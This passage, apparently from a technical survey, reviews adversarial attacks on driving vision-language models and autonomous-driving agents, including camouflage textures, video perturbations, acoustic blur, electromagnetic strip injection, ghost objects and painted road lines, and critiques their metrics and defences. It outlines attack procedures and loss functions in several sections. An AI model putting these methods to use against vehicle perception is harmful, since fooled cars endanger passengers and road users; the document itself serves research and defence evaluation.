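The attack makes the car more cautious by this measure, even though it speeds the car up when it should slow down. A test of direction would need to report safe and dangerous scenes separately. For the car to lean left or right, the text would need to name a side, or the victim model would need to happen to favor one. The scores that follow have no sign, so they cannot show either effect.

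### CAD on questions, in simulation and on small vehicles

Wang and colleagues report that CAD lowered the average score on driving questions by 19.60%, compared with 4.68% for transferred PGD (projected gradient descent). However, PGD, the standard many-step gradient attack, is a weak baseline for transfer attacks because it tends to overfit its surrogate model. The perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, is also large and could leave visible marks on a plain surface such as the sky or the road.

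| Test of CAD | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, score on driving questions | 44.88 | 35.57 |
| LMDrive, driving score | 49.29 | 39.99 |
| Small robot vehicles, completed runs | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

A later test with Wang and colleagues' published images found a smaller effect on Dolphins. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on the dataset that accompanied CAD, which has five levels, from clean images (level 0) to the strongest attack (level 4). The scores below are for Dolphins without a defence. Each score combines the accuracy of the answers, their similarity in wording to reference answers and a mark from a GPT model.

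| Question about | Clean | Strongest attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 47.75 | 35.40 | −12.35 |
| Traffic lights | 62.20 | 59.03 | −3.17 |
| Time of day | 36.79 | 40.47 | +3.68 |
| Type of scene | 47.45 | 46.69 | −0.76 |
| Objects | 37.04 | 33.82 | −3.22 |
| Detailed description | 38.96 | 36.44 | −2.52 |

Peng and colleagues report that the overall score fell from 45.03 to 40.86, or 4.17 points. But the six scores under attack in the table average 41.98, which makes the fall 3.05 points. Both figures are less than half the 9.31-point fall that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model. Differences in how the model ran, or in which GPT model marked the answers, may explain part of the gap.

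The breakdown by question type matters more for safety than the total. Questions about the weather account for two thirds of the net fall, and a car that mistakes a cloudy day for a sunny one will usually drive no differently. Scores on questions about traffic lights fell much less, and at level 3 they were 63.70, slightly higher than on clean images.

Tests on LMDrive, which follows written instructions in the CARLA simulator, give more direct evidence about driving. When Wang and colleagues attacked frames at 50-frame intervals, LMDrive's driving score (route completion multiplied by penalties for violations) fell by 9.30 points, or 19%. If each interval contained one attacked frame, the attack changed only 2% of the images. A single wrong steering value would normally have little effect on a car's position, but a language model may use earlier frames or its own earlier conclusions as context,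 so one attacked image could affect several decisions.

The score alone does not show whether the car hit something or just stopped earlier. Under CARLA's older scoring system, one extra collision with another vehicle on about half of the routes would lower an average score of 49.29 as much as the attack did, and such collisions can happen by chance in CARLA.

Wang and colleagues used visible patches in their trials with small robot vehicles. The vehicles completed 72.22% of the clean runs and 11.11% of the attacked ones. The reported drop of 61.11% is in percentage points; relative to the clean runs, the completion rate fell by about 85%. In some cases, the vehicle drove straight into the obstacle vehicle that carried the patches.

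Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the patches had no effect and the runs were independent, two or fewer of the 15 completed runs would be patched runs only about once in 4,000 times. But 18 patched runs are too few to estimate the completion rate precisely, and 2 completions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 33%. The vehicles were also unreliable without patches, failing more than a quarter of their clean runs.

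The two counts compare a patch with no patch, so they cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of any unfamiliar picture on an obstacle. Small vehicles also drive slowly through simple surroundings, and a patch can fill more of the camera's view than it would on a public road.

### Camouflage that disturbs the encoder and projector

A texture that covers a whole vehicle can stay visible from more angles than a flat patch. In September 2025, Kong, Yu and colleagues computed such a texture for a car in the driving model's view (*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). Their attack disturbs the features in the vision encoder and in the projector, which converts visual features into a form the language model can use. Unlike CAD, it uses no deceptive text.

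At each layer l, the method selects the features Z_l that the texture has already changed most, and then minimises

Σₗ (αₗ / |Zₗ|) · Σᵢ cos(Fₗ(x)ᵢ, Fₗ(x_adv)ᵢ)

where F stands for the features and α for the weight of a layer. The best weights were 0.4 for the encoder and 0.6 for the projector. Another term keeps neighbouring pixels similar, so that the texture looks smoother. The calculation does not use the driver's instruction, and the attack aims to change the answer to any instruction. This makes it untargeted in both its loss and its goal.

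Kong and colleagues trained the texture on 6,000 CARLA images of a car from different distances and angles. They mainly attacked Dolphins and measured success separately for three kinds of task.

| Change to the image | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| RAUCA, an earlier camouflage attack | 14% | 40% | 18% |
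| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The new attack's average is 54%, 30 points above RAUCA's. The random texture is a valuable control, because it shows that an odd-looking car was not enough to cause these failures. The weak result for faint patterns is less conclusive. A pixel attack has a strict budget, while camouflage can use any colours on the car. (The paper gives the pixel attack an average of 7%, but its three rates average 4.7%.)

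Planning failed far more often than perception. This suggests that a model can describe a scene correctly and still recommend the wrong action, which does not fit easily with CAD's idea that mistakes start in perception and spread. However, planning questions may just be easier to disrupt.

The texture worked in 78% of cases at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres. It was least effective at the lowest of the three camera angles, 22.5°, so Kong and colleagues included three times as many training images from that angle. Even 22.5° is steep for a driving camera, because a dashboard camera points almost horizontally at the car ahead. If they measured distance from the camera to the car, a camera 5 metres away at 22.5° is about 1.9 metres above the part of the car it points at. The distances are also short, since 10 metres is very close at motorway speed.

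The method's more basic limitation as a black-box attack is that it still succeeds mainly in white-box settings, as Kong and colleagues write in their conclusion. They leave better transfer to future work. The encoder of Dolphins is a version of CLIP, whose original weights are public. If the training of Dolphins left these largely unchanged, an attacker could calculate the encoder loss without access to the finished driving model. One of their comparisons suggests how well this might work. Before they improved the sampling of angles and distances, attacks using the encoder loss alone succeeded in 38% of cases, compared with 42% for the projector loss and 45% for both.

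### Attacks on motion in a video

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, extended transfer attacks to whole videos. Their attack, STCA, disturbs both the content of single frames and the connection between neighbouring ones:

1. The models Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA write captions for the clean video, and CLIP selects the three that match it best.
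2. CLIP also selects the 60 frames that best match those captions.
3. An object detector marks vehicles, people and other objects. Within these areas, the attacker moves the features of each frame away from the captions, using a surrogate called TCL.
4. A second surrogate, LanguageBind, guides further changes in areas that differ between one frame's object mask and the next. These changes reduce the match with the captions and the similarity between neighbouring frames.

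CAD pulls an image towards a false text, whereas STCA mainly pushes a video away from true texts. STCA therefore doesn't steer the errors towards any particular meaning. The attacker needs the complete video in advance, so STCA suits tests on recordings but not on a camera feed from a moving car.

The budget is 32/255 for changes to single frames and 16/255 for changes based on motion. If the second limit applies to frames the attack has already altered, a pixel in both areas can change by up to 48 brightness levels. The table gives success rates on 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam recordings.

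| Victim | PGD on TCL | STCA, single frames only | Full STCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 47.2% | 32.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.8% | 45.0% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins | 36.2% | 46.9% | 46.2% |

On 85 scenes from nuScenes, another driving dataset, the full attack reached 83% for Video-LLaVA, 96.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 47.1% for Dolphins. Bin Jahlan and colleagues conclude that disturbing motion adds a great deal to an attack on single frames. On BDD100K, however, the motion stage made no difference for Dolphins, the only target model trained specifically for driving.

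The improvement on the two general models may have causes other than the motion idea. Unlike PGD on one surrogate, the full attack uses a second surrogate and makes a second round of changes. A fair test of the motion idea would give the single-frame attack the same surrogates and total budget.

The second surrogate is also part of the victim when the victim is Video-LLaVA, which takes its visual encoders from LanguageBind (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023). *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (2025) describes the encoder as frozen in the first stage of training, when only the projector is trained. The attacker therefore has the victim's encoder or one very close to it. The attacker also uses Video-LLaVA's captions to build the perturbation, which breaks the no-query rule. For both reasons, the rise from 32.6% to 71% is weak evidence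 that the attack transfers to an unknown model.

Qwen2.5-VL is a better test of transfer, yet the success rate against it is even higher. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that it may depend more on motion than the other models do. Their definition of success could also explain the higher rate.

### When different words count as a failure

STCA counts an attack as successful if the model's description of a video shares too few words with its description of the clean version. For the sets of words A and B in the two answers, the overlap is

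J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and the attack succeeds if J is below 0.5. Take the answers "The car should slow down for the pedestrian" and "The vehicle should brake for the person crossing". They have three words in common out of eleven, so J = 0.27 and the attack has succeeded, although both answers recommend the same safe action. Now compare "The car should stop before the crossing" with "The car should not stop before the crossing". Here J = 0.86, and the attack has failed.

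Some changes that STCA counts are real mistakes. In one example, Dolphins was describing a recording rather than driving. It first said that the car drove forward and then stopped, but after the attack it mentioned only driving forward.

The success rates also lack a baseline. Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked about each clean video once and each attacked video once, and they report no result for random noise. If a model varies its wording, two answers about the same clean video may fall below the threshold. Even if a model always repeats its answer, a harmless change to the image could change the wording. A success rate of 84.2% would be much weaker evidence that the attack works if random noise of the same size reached 60%.

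A model's style could therefore explain some of the differences between victims. Long, varied descriptions contain many words that could change. Dolphins uses a narrower driving vocabulary and often starts its answers the same way, which should keep the overlap high even if the meaning changes. Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate against Dolphins to greater robustness from specialised training, but their measure cannot distinguish robustness from repetitive wording.

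A driving model's wording can change considerably without a driving error. In Kong and colleagues' tests, a random texture lowered the average of three word-based similarity scores from 1 to 0.60 but caused no failures in planning, prediction or perception. An older camouflage attack had nearly the same average similarity, 0.57, but succeeded in 18% of cases.

Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem. In the same tests, GPT-4 scored answers under the older attack at 8.4 out of 10, slightly higher than the 8.2 for answers under the harmless random texture. Answers under the strongest attack scored much lower, at 4.3. Overall quality scores may detect widespread damage but miss a single wrong instruction in an otherwise good answer.

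Scores can also hide failures. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with clean images, damaged images and no image. Without an image, the models often scored about as well as with a clean one, because they could produce plausible answers from the question and general knowledge. In a test like that, an attack could remove everything useful from the picture and hardly lower the score.

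Unbalanced questions make this worse. In DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's next movement are "going straight". An attack that made a model always give this answer would leave it about 78.6% accurate on these questions, although the car would never turn. If the model had scored 80% before the attack, its accuracy would drop by only 1.4 points, and the attack would look harmless. Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark.

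Small changes in an average score are also hard to interpret because attacks can raise it. Peng and colleagues tested six other attacks on Dolphins, and three raised its score above the clean 45.03. Perturbations from *AdvCLIP*, which an attacker builds on a public encoder, raised it to 47.44. This 2.41-point gain is not much smaller than the drop of 3 to 4 points they measured for CAD. Either some of these perturbations help the model answer, or the score moves by a few points for reasons unrelated to safety.

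Under a stricter rule, an attack succeeds only if the model still gives a valid driving decision and that decision is wrong. *ADVEDM* (2025) uses this rule for attacks that change how a model sees particular objects, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. A wrong answer like "The vehicle should turn left" is more dangerous than nonsense, which the rest of the driving system could reject. On 100 road images from each of two datasets, one of them DriveLM, the attacks averaged more than 70% and 75% success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the high success on Dolphins to full access to the model.

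Nonsense output can still be a failure in an untargeted attack, since a car without a usable command may stop in traffic, but a test should count it separately from a wrong command. Fernandez and colleagues come closer to measuring danger by listing the unsafe actions for each scene. Using these lists, they found that patches transferred between Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

### A defence that changes the picture or the prompt

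Peng and colleagues published NutVLM in February 2026 as a defence against both patches and faint patterns over the whole image. It works without retraining the driving model:

1. A small network reconstructs the image block by block. Large errors suggest an attack, and their distribution shows whether it is a patch or a pattern across the image.
2. If the errors cluster in one place, NutVLM covers that area with grey.
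3. If they are spread out, CLIP compares the image with the user's instruction. When the match is poor, NutVLM adds words to the instruction that should bring the two closer together.

NutVLM adjusts the instruction's features in three gradient steps and then looks up the nearest entries in the model's vocabulary. These added words do not form a readable sentence, and in one example they include "remncar" and a row of exclamation marks.

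This defence moves the instruction towards the CLIP features of the attacked image, but CAD has already moved those features towards a deceptive text, so the new wording could reinforce the false description. A penalty for moving too far from the original instruction limits this effect but does not rule it out.

The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% is the sum of 1.06 points for whole-image attacks and 3.83 points for patches. No single test showed an average improvement that large. The two figures are averages on different measures. One measure combines accuracy, wording and a score given by GPT, while the other uses only a GPT score. Both averages also include clean images.

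The table gives Dolphins' overall scores on the whole-image attacks from CAD's dataset. Because the reported totals do not always match the scores for the six kinds of question, it also includes the averages of those scores.

| Attack level | No defence, reported | No defence, average of six scores | NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 45.03 | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| 1 | 45.52 | 45.52 | 45.71 |
| 2 | 43.58 | 43.86 | 44.97 |
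| 3 | 43.56 | 43.56 | 44.59 |
| 4 | 40.86 | 41.98 | 41.74 |

NutVLM's largest gain, 1.80 points, came on clean, unattacked images. At the strongest attack level, it improved the reported total by 0.88 points, but according to the scores for the separate questions, Dolphins did slightly better without the defence. With NutVLM, its score on traffic lights fell from 59.03 to 54.77, while its score on the time of day, which matters less for driving, rose from 40.47 to 45.28.

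At the strongest attack level, six other defences, including JPEG compression and smoothing, left Dolphins with a lower score than the reported 40.86 without any defence. One of these, total variation minimisation, reduced the score to 38.15 even on clean images, a larger drop than CAD's strongest images caused without a defence.

NutVLM's results are more convincing against patches. On questions about traffic signs, the GPT score at the strongest level rose from 50.86 to 53.64, compared with 55.57 for clean images without a defence. The average across all levels rose from 52.48 to 56.31. Covering a suspicious area in grey is a direct way to remove a patch, but if the area is large, it can also hide a sign or a pedestrian. The detector classified 71.89% of the driving images correctly.

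These tests used a fixed set of attacked images made before the defence. An attacker who knew about NutVLM could include its detector in the loss and search for perturbations that the detector misses. Peng and colleagues also chose the number of gradient steps because it gave the best score, 41.74, and they report that same score as the level 4 result, so new images would give a fairer estimate.

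Slow processing is another obstacle to using the results in a car. On one graphics card, Dolphins processed 0.46 frames a second without the step that changes the instruction and 0.44 with it. The step adds little delay, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres between answers either way.

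## Simulated drives with a disturbed camera image

Sahu and colleagues published a closed-loop test of untargeted, no-query attacks in February 2026. They let two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, drive through dense traffic in CARLA while one of three disturbances (blur, coloured strips or faint ghost objects) altered the camera images. All other sensors, including the lidar, worked normally.

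The disturbances come from earlier research on object detectors. The blur and the strips imitate hardware faults and need no surrogate model, so only the ghost objects test whether a computed perturbation transfers to another model.

### Blur caused by sound

Many cameras have a stabiliser that measures shaking with accelerometers and gyroscopes, then moves the lens or adjusts the picture to compensate. Each of these sensors contains a small mass that shifts when the camera moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency also shifts it, so the sensor registers motion even if the camera is still. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to make a stabiliser correct for motion that never happened, which blurs the picture.

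The amount of blur depends on the false reading and the exposure time T. A false rotation ω around the lens axis turns the image during the exposure by

β = ω · T

In one test, sound produced a false gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians a second. If the reading were for rotation around the lens axis and the exposure lasted 1/50 of a second, the image would turn by 0.01 radians. A point 500 pixels from the centre would smear over 5 pixels, while the centre would stay sharp. Longer exposures at night would make the blur worse.

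On 400 road images with simulated blur, the attack could hide every targeted object from five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving system. Ji and colleagues then aimed an ultrasonic speaker at a smartphone about 10 cm away in a moving car. They hid a chosen object in 98.3% of frames, made a chosen object appear in 43.7%, and caused one object to be detected as another in 43.1%. The 1,800 frames come from only 12 five-second videos, four for each goal, so they are far from independent. The team did not test a camera built into a vehicle.

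Their attacker uses the detector's confidence scores to search for the most effective blur. Sahu and colleagues apply a blur filter without searching, which fits their no-query rule. They do not report how strong the blur is, so readers can't match their results to a particular loudness or distance.

### Coloured strips from electromagnetic interference

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, attacked the connection between a camera's image sensor and its processor. Each light-sensitive element has a red, green or blue filter, and the rows alternate between blue-green and green-red. A strip forms in four steps:

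1. Electromagnetic interference corrupts a row on its way to the processor.
2. The receiver detects the error with a checksum and discards the row, as *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) explains.
3. The next row takes its place. From there on the processor treats green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green.
4. The loss of another row further down restores the correct order.

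The area between the two lost rows usually turns purple. If two neighbouring rows disappear together, the order stays correct and there is no strip. Grey, black and white surfaces hardly change, because their red, green and blue values are equal.

The interference worked on eight cameras, from up to 30 cm away. In tests with three of them, a single strip made at least one object vanish, appear or change class in 82.7% to 98.5% of attacks, depending on the detector. This criterion is easy to meet in a street scene with many objects. Jiang and colleagues also attached a device costing less than $40 to a dashcam in a car and caused all three kinds of error. Their attacker has no regular access to the camera's images during the attack and accepts any mistake, much like the attacker in the CARLA tests.

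For those tests, Sahu and colleagues used a simulation from *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) that swaps the colours in chosen rows. Liao and colleagues compared it with 300 images from real attacks and found no significant difference in the damage to a dozen detectors, though this does not prove that the effects are equal. Liao and colleagues also copied the number and position of the real strips, so the comparison mainly tests the colours.

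Adding 13 to 20 strips to driving images reduced the accuracy of vehicle detection by 56% to 71%, depending on the weather, time of day and type of road. The accuracy of marking the drivable area fell by only 11% to 14%. One reason may be that asphalt and white lane markings are nearly grey. On this evidence, strips should make a car miss other vehicles more often than misjudge where it can drive.

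### Ghost objects within a small budget

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, wanted to slow object detectors down by making them find many objects that are not there. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a detector on public images and store the objects it finds.
2. Divide the target image into a grid and paste stored objects into cells where the victim detects few.
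3. Query the victim and replace the pieces that it does not detect.
4. Reduce the colour changes step by step until every pixel is within the budget, and keep checking the victim's output.

The attack takes up to 4,000 queries and succeeds if the attacked model detects more than 20 additional objects. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, it succeeded on up to 83% of images for the most vulnerable detector. With a budget of 8/255, the success rate was between 0% and 9% for six detectors and zero for two commercial services.

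Sahu and colleagues used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 without querying the driving agents, so probably few of the ghost objects worked as Chen and colleagues intended. Slower processing cannot explain any damage either, because CARLA waited for the agent's response before the next time step. Any collisions the perturbations caused must have come from changes in what the agent computed from the image. An attacker on a real road would have only 50 milliseconds to prepare each frame, unless the perturbation was universal.

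### Two agents on one route

Both agents drove the same 1,130-metre route at 20 frames a second. The attacks altered every frame, every 4th frame (25% of images) or every 11th (9%). The table gives the driving scores. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24. Interfuser committed no violations but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

| Disturbance | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
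|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.47 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4/255 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, 8/255 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Strips, low severity | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Strips, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Strips, high | 0.26 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

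Blur on every frame had the clearest effect. Transfuser still covered 65% of the route, but it ran three red lights and had 11 collisions. Each kind of collision has its own penalty factor, so the score indicates that the car hit five vehicles and six static objects. Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route and spent 45% of its drive outside its lane. Both agents did better as the blur became less frequent.

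The strips show no such pattern. At high severity, strips in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately. With strips in every 4th frame, the car drove perfectly, and with strips in every 11th frame, it hit three vehicles. Interfuser scored 100 in three attacked runs, well above its clean score. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important at a critical moment. That is plausible, but ordinary variation between CARLA runs could produce the same irregular results.

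They also conclude that ghost objects do more damage with a larger budget. Three of the six comparisons support this, two show no change, and in the other the score rose from 1.1 to 21.6.

### Attacks on only some frames

The paper's boldest claim is that disturbing about two frames a second can lead to dangerous driving. Each wrong command lasts one twentieth of a second before a clean image arrives. A car at 36 km/h covers half a metre in that time, so a single steering error has little time to move it out of its lane.

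Sahu and colleagues point out that a small change in one control command can alter the rest of the drive, including the behaviour of other road users. If the car brakes for a moment, it reaches the next junction slightly later and meets different vehicles there. A harmless change might therefore also have led to a collision. Separating the effect of the attack from the effect of any small change would require runs with random noise in every 11th frame, and the paper reports none.

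With ghost objects or low-severity strips in every 11th frame, Transfuser scored 60 in all three runs, the result of a single collision with a vehicle. That could be chance, so these runs are weak evidence for the attack. The blur results are more convincing because both agents do steadily worse as the blur becomes more frequent. If the order of the three intervals were random, this would happen in both agents 1 time in 36.

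Some of these patterns would also be hard to produce with real equipment. When Ji and colleagues attacked the smartphone, they waited for the sound signal to stabilize before recording the blurred video. Switching blur on for single frames five times a second would be much harder. Electromagnetic interference suits intermittent attacks better, because Jiang and colleagues could time their pulses by detecting the faint signals a camera leaks as it transmits each frame. In the simulation, the disturbance reached all of an agent's cameras, so an attacker outside a real car might need several speakers or antennas.

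### Leaving the lane or stopping in it

Sahu and colleagues plot the car's signed distance from the lane centre for attacks on every frame, with positive values to the left. In their tables, the average unsigned distance is 1.47 metres for Transfuser with blur, 5.13 metres for Interfuser with blur, and 1.04 metres for Transfuser with high-severity strips. It is below 0.4 metres in all the other attacked runs.

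Even the signed curves would not be enough to show that these attacks push cars to one side. Three large deviations would all fall on the same side by chance 1 time in 4, and all three come from a single route. The average can also be misleading when a car gets stuck. CARLA waits 180 seconds before ending such a run, which adds 3,600 measurements from almost the same place. A large signed average might then mostly reflect which side of the road the obstacle was on.

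There is little reason to expect the disturbances to cause a lean to the left or right, because the strips cross the full width of the image and an ordinary blur filter affects both sides equally. Any lean would have to come from the model, the road or the traffic. Blur reduces contrast, so, like dispersion reduction, it might make a car run wide on bends in both directions.

Low scores can result from very different failures. With blur on every frame, Transfuser scored 0.13 after driving about 730 metres and hitting 11 things. With high-severity strips on every frame, it scored 0.26 because it stopped after about three metres. According to the caption of the deviation plots, the car in this second run left its lane and got stuck against an obstacle, but the list of violations includes no collision or driving outside the lane. Medium-severity strips on every frame also slowed Transfuser down.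 It ran out of time after 70% of the route, without a violation and closer to the lane centre than in its clean run.

In most failures, the car kept driving and stayed in its lane. It never left its lane in 33 of the 36 attacked runs, but in 26 of these 33 it hit something or ran a red light. In 13 of Transfuser's 18 attacked runs, its average distance from the lane centre was smaller than without an attack. This agrees with Liao and colleagues' finding that strips damage vehicle detection much more than drivable-space detection. A study that measured only steering angles or lane position would have missed most of the failures.

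### Interfuser's safety controller

Interfuser predicts a path, a map of nearby objects and the state of traffic rules such as red lights. A safety controller uses these predictions to set the steering, throttle and brake. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's better results under attack. Interfuser's average score over its 18 attacked runs was 56.7, or 24% below its clean score, while Transfuser's was 34.7, or 65% below its own clean score.

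The violations give a less favourable picture:

| Total over 18 attacked runs | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 51 | 13 |
| Of these, with pedestrians | 1 | 4 |
| Red lights run | 4 | 12 |

The pedestrian counts follow from the penalty factors. For example, with blur on every 4th frame, Interfuser had one collision and ran one red light. Its penalty factor of 0.35 is possible only if the collision was with a pedestrian (0.5 for the pedestrian × 0.7 for the red light).

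Interfuser may have had fewer collisions because lidar was intact in all of these runs and its safety controller could use it to detect vehicles ahead. But lidar cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green, so the controller has to rely on the disturbed images for that. The comparison does not isolate the controller's effect, because the two agents also differ in their networks and training. Running Interfuser with the controller switched off would have been a better test.

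The attacks seem to have caused Interfuser's red-light violations, since Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that such violations hardly vary between identical CARLA runs. However, Interfuser's clean run ended after 74% of the route, 290 metres before the finish, and ten of Interfuser's 12 red-light violations happened in runs that covered the whole route. If the traffic light is in those last 290 metres, Interfuser might have driven through it on red without an attack too.

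Interfuser finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs but failed to finish it without an attack. The disturbances may have hidden distant objects that would otherwise have made it stop unnecessarily. Less caution would explain both the completed routes and some of the violations, but the paper does not test this.

### How much a single route can establish

The scores match whole numbers of violations, so each one appears to come from a single run. Each agent therefore has only one clean run as the baseline for 18 attacked runs. Three of Transfuser's 19 runs scored 100, including the clean one. If the disturbances had no effect and the runs differed only by chance, the clean run would still be among those three about 16% of the time. Transfuser's clean score of 100 and its many lower attacked scores are therefore weaker evidence of an effect than they seem.

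Continuous blur still stands out because one agent had eleven collisions and ran three red lights, far too many to blame on one unlucky encounter, and the other agent also failed badly. This single route shows that two advanced agents can fail when severe blur affects all their cameras, even with working lidar. It doesn't show how often they would fail on other roads, in lighter traffic or with weaker blur.

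The ghost objects are more relevant to black-box perturbations, because they are the only disturbance here that an attacker has to compute. They lowered the score in all 12 runs, and Transfuser's average fell to 28.6. But these tests had no random-noise control either. A few repeated runs with noise at 8/255 would have been more informative than another severity level for the strips.

### Detecting a disturbed image

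Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector that works outside the driving agent and needs only its camera images. It takes the left, centre and right views from the current moment and the one before:

1. A small image network turns each picture into a list of 64 numbers.
2. One module compares the three cameras, whose views overlap.
3. Another module compares the current images with the previous ones.
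4. A classifier labels the current images as normal, blurred, containing ghost objects or containing strips.

The detector is based on the idea that an attack disturbs the agreement between overlapping views or between successive frames. The researchers trained it on 11,210 samples from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 from another, and it classified every test sample correctly. Each decision takes 0.16 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving.

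AD² may have reached perfect accuracy by learning what the three disturbances look like, rather than by comparing views and frames. Blur and coloured strips are easy to recognise in a single picture, and CyberDet, an earlier detector that analyses differences within an image, reached 98.1% on the same test. The paper does not report how AD² performs without either comparison module.

The detector gave no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. Even if these were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The samples all come from one simulated route, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would handle rain on the lens, low sun or a dirty camera.

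New attacks are a harder problem, because AD² has to assign every image to one of its four classes. Electromagnetic attacks alone can produce more kinds of error than the simulated strips:

- *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes rainbow-like strips that appear when an attacker tunes the signal carefully.
- *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) also lists noisy pixels, and explains that the signal's frequency, power, duration and distance all affect the result.
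- Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, designed an attack that can insert any grey or coloured picture into the image from a CCD camera, a type common in professional and scientific work.

AD² might label some of these as strips and others as normal. Sahu and colleagues tried methods for detecting unusual images without learning specific attacks. These methods partly separated blurred images from normal ones, but did not separate images with ghost objects or strips.

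Their tests also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that background noise would make it difficult to produce the very precise sound or electromagnetic signals needed to evade it. That argument is reasonable for attacks from outside the car but much less so for ghost objects, where the attacker already controls individual pixels. Such an attacker could train a similar detector in CARLA and search for perturbations that fool both it and a surrogate driving model.

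The detector has not yet controlled a car's response to an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop or switch to a backup controller, and leave this to future work. A safe stop would prevent some collisions, but it would also make an untargeted attack easy, because anyone who could put a few strips in the image could stop the car without fooling the driving model.

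## Simulated drives with patches and painted lines

A painted line or a poster stays where it is while the car drives past. The attacker controls only part of the camera image, the distance and angle keep changing, and the car may steer back after a first error. Studies in the CARLA simulator have tested such attacks, but they gave the attacker very different kinds of access. Some attackers could watch a thousand trial drives, some had the vision model's weights, and some could query one model before attacking another. None of these studies tested an attacker who makes no queries and accepts any failure, so they provide only indirect evidence about that case.

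### Searching for harmful lines

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on simulated roads. They chose lines because drivers would take them for skid marks. They attacked two networks that came with an early version of CARLA, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by trial and error. Both turned the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake.

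A single line has two parameters, its position and its angle, and two lines that need not be parallel have four. An earlier paper, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019), stepped through positions and angles on a coarse grid. At the same resolution, two independent lines would take 12,960 simulated drives. The paper estimates that this would take around 45 days for one scenario, but at its own figure of 20 to 40 seconds per drive, it would take three to six days.

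They used Bayesian optimisation to make do with 1,000 drives:

1. Paint lines at random, let the car drive, and compute a score for how far its driving changed. Do this 400 times.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For any untested pattern δ, it gives an expected score and a measure of uncertainty.
3. Pick the pattern with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)], where f is the score and y_max the best score so far.
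4. Let the car drive past this pattern, add the result to the data and return to step 2. Do this 600 times.

A pattern can have a high expected improvement because similar patterns did well or because nobody has tried anything like it.

The researchers compared three scores. With θₜ as the steering in frame t and pₜ as the car's position, these were

- steering sum: Σ θₜ, as high as possible to push right or as low as possible to push left
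- absolute steering difference: Σ |θₜ − θₜ(clean)|
- path deviation: the distance between the positions pₜ and those of a clean drive.

The steering sum requires the attacker to choose a side, while the other two scores count errors in either direction and so suit an untargeted attack. None of the three requires the network's weights, but the two steering scores require its output in every frame, which an outsider could not read. Path deviation requires only the car's position, which someone could measure from the roadside, but they would have to repaint the road up to 1,000 times and get the same car to drive past each time. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the driving model to run in a simulator.

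The table gives the share of the 600 guided drives in which the car entered the opposite lane.

| Score | Left bend | Straight road | Right bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% | 1.0% | 24.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

The search keeps returning to patterns that have already worked, so these percentages reflect the search more than the danger of a line on the road. Random placement also found harmful lines, but fewer.

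The steering sum did badly on the straight road because the car corrected itself, and steering back to the right cancels an earlier error to the left. A signed average of the steering has the same problem in any closed-loop test of direction, so the signed distance from the lane centre is a better measure of which way an attack pushed the car.

### Why right bends were the weak spot

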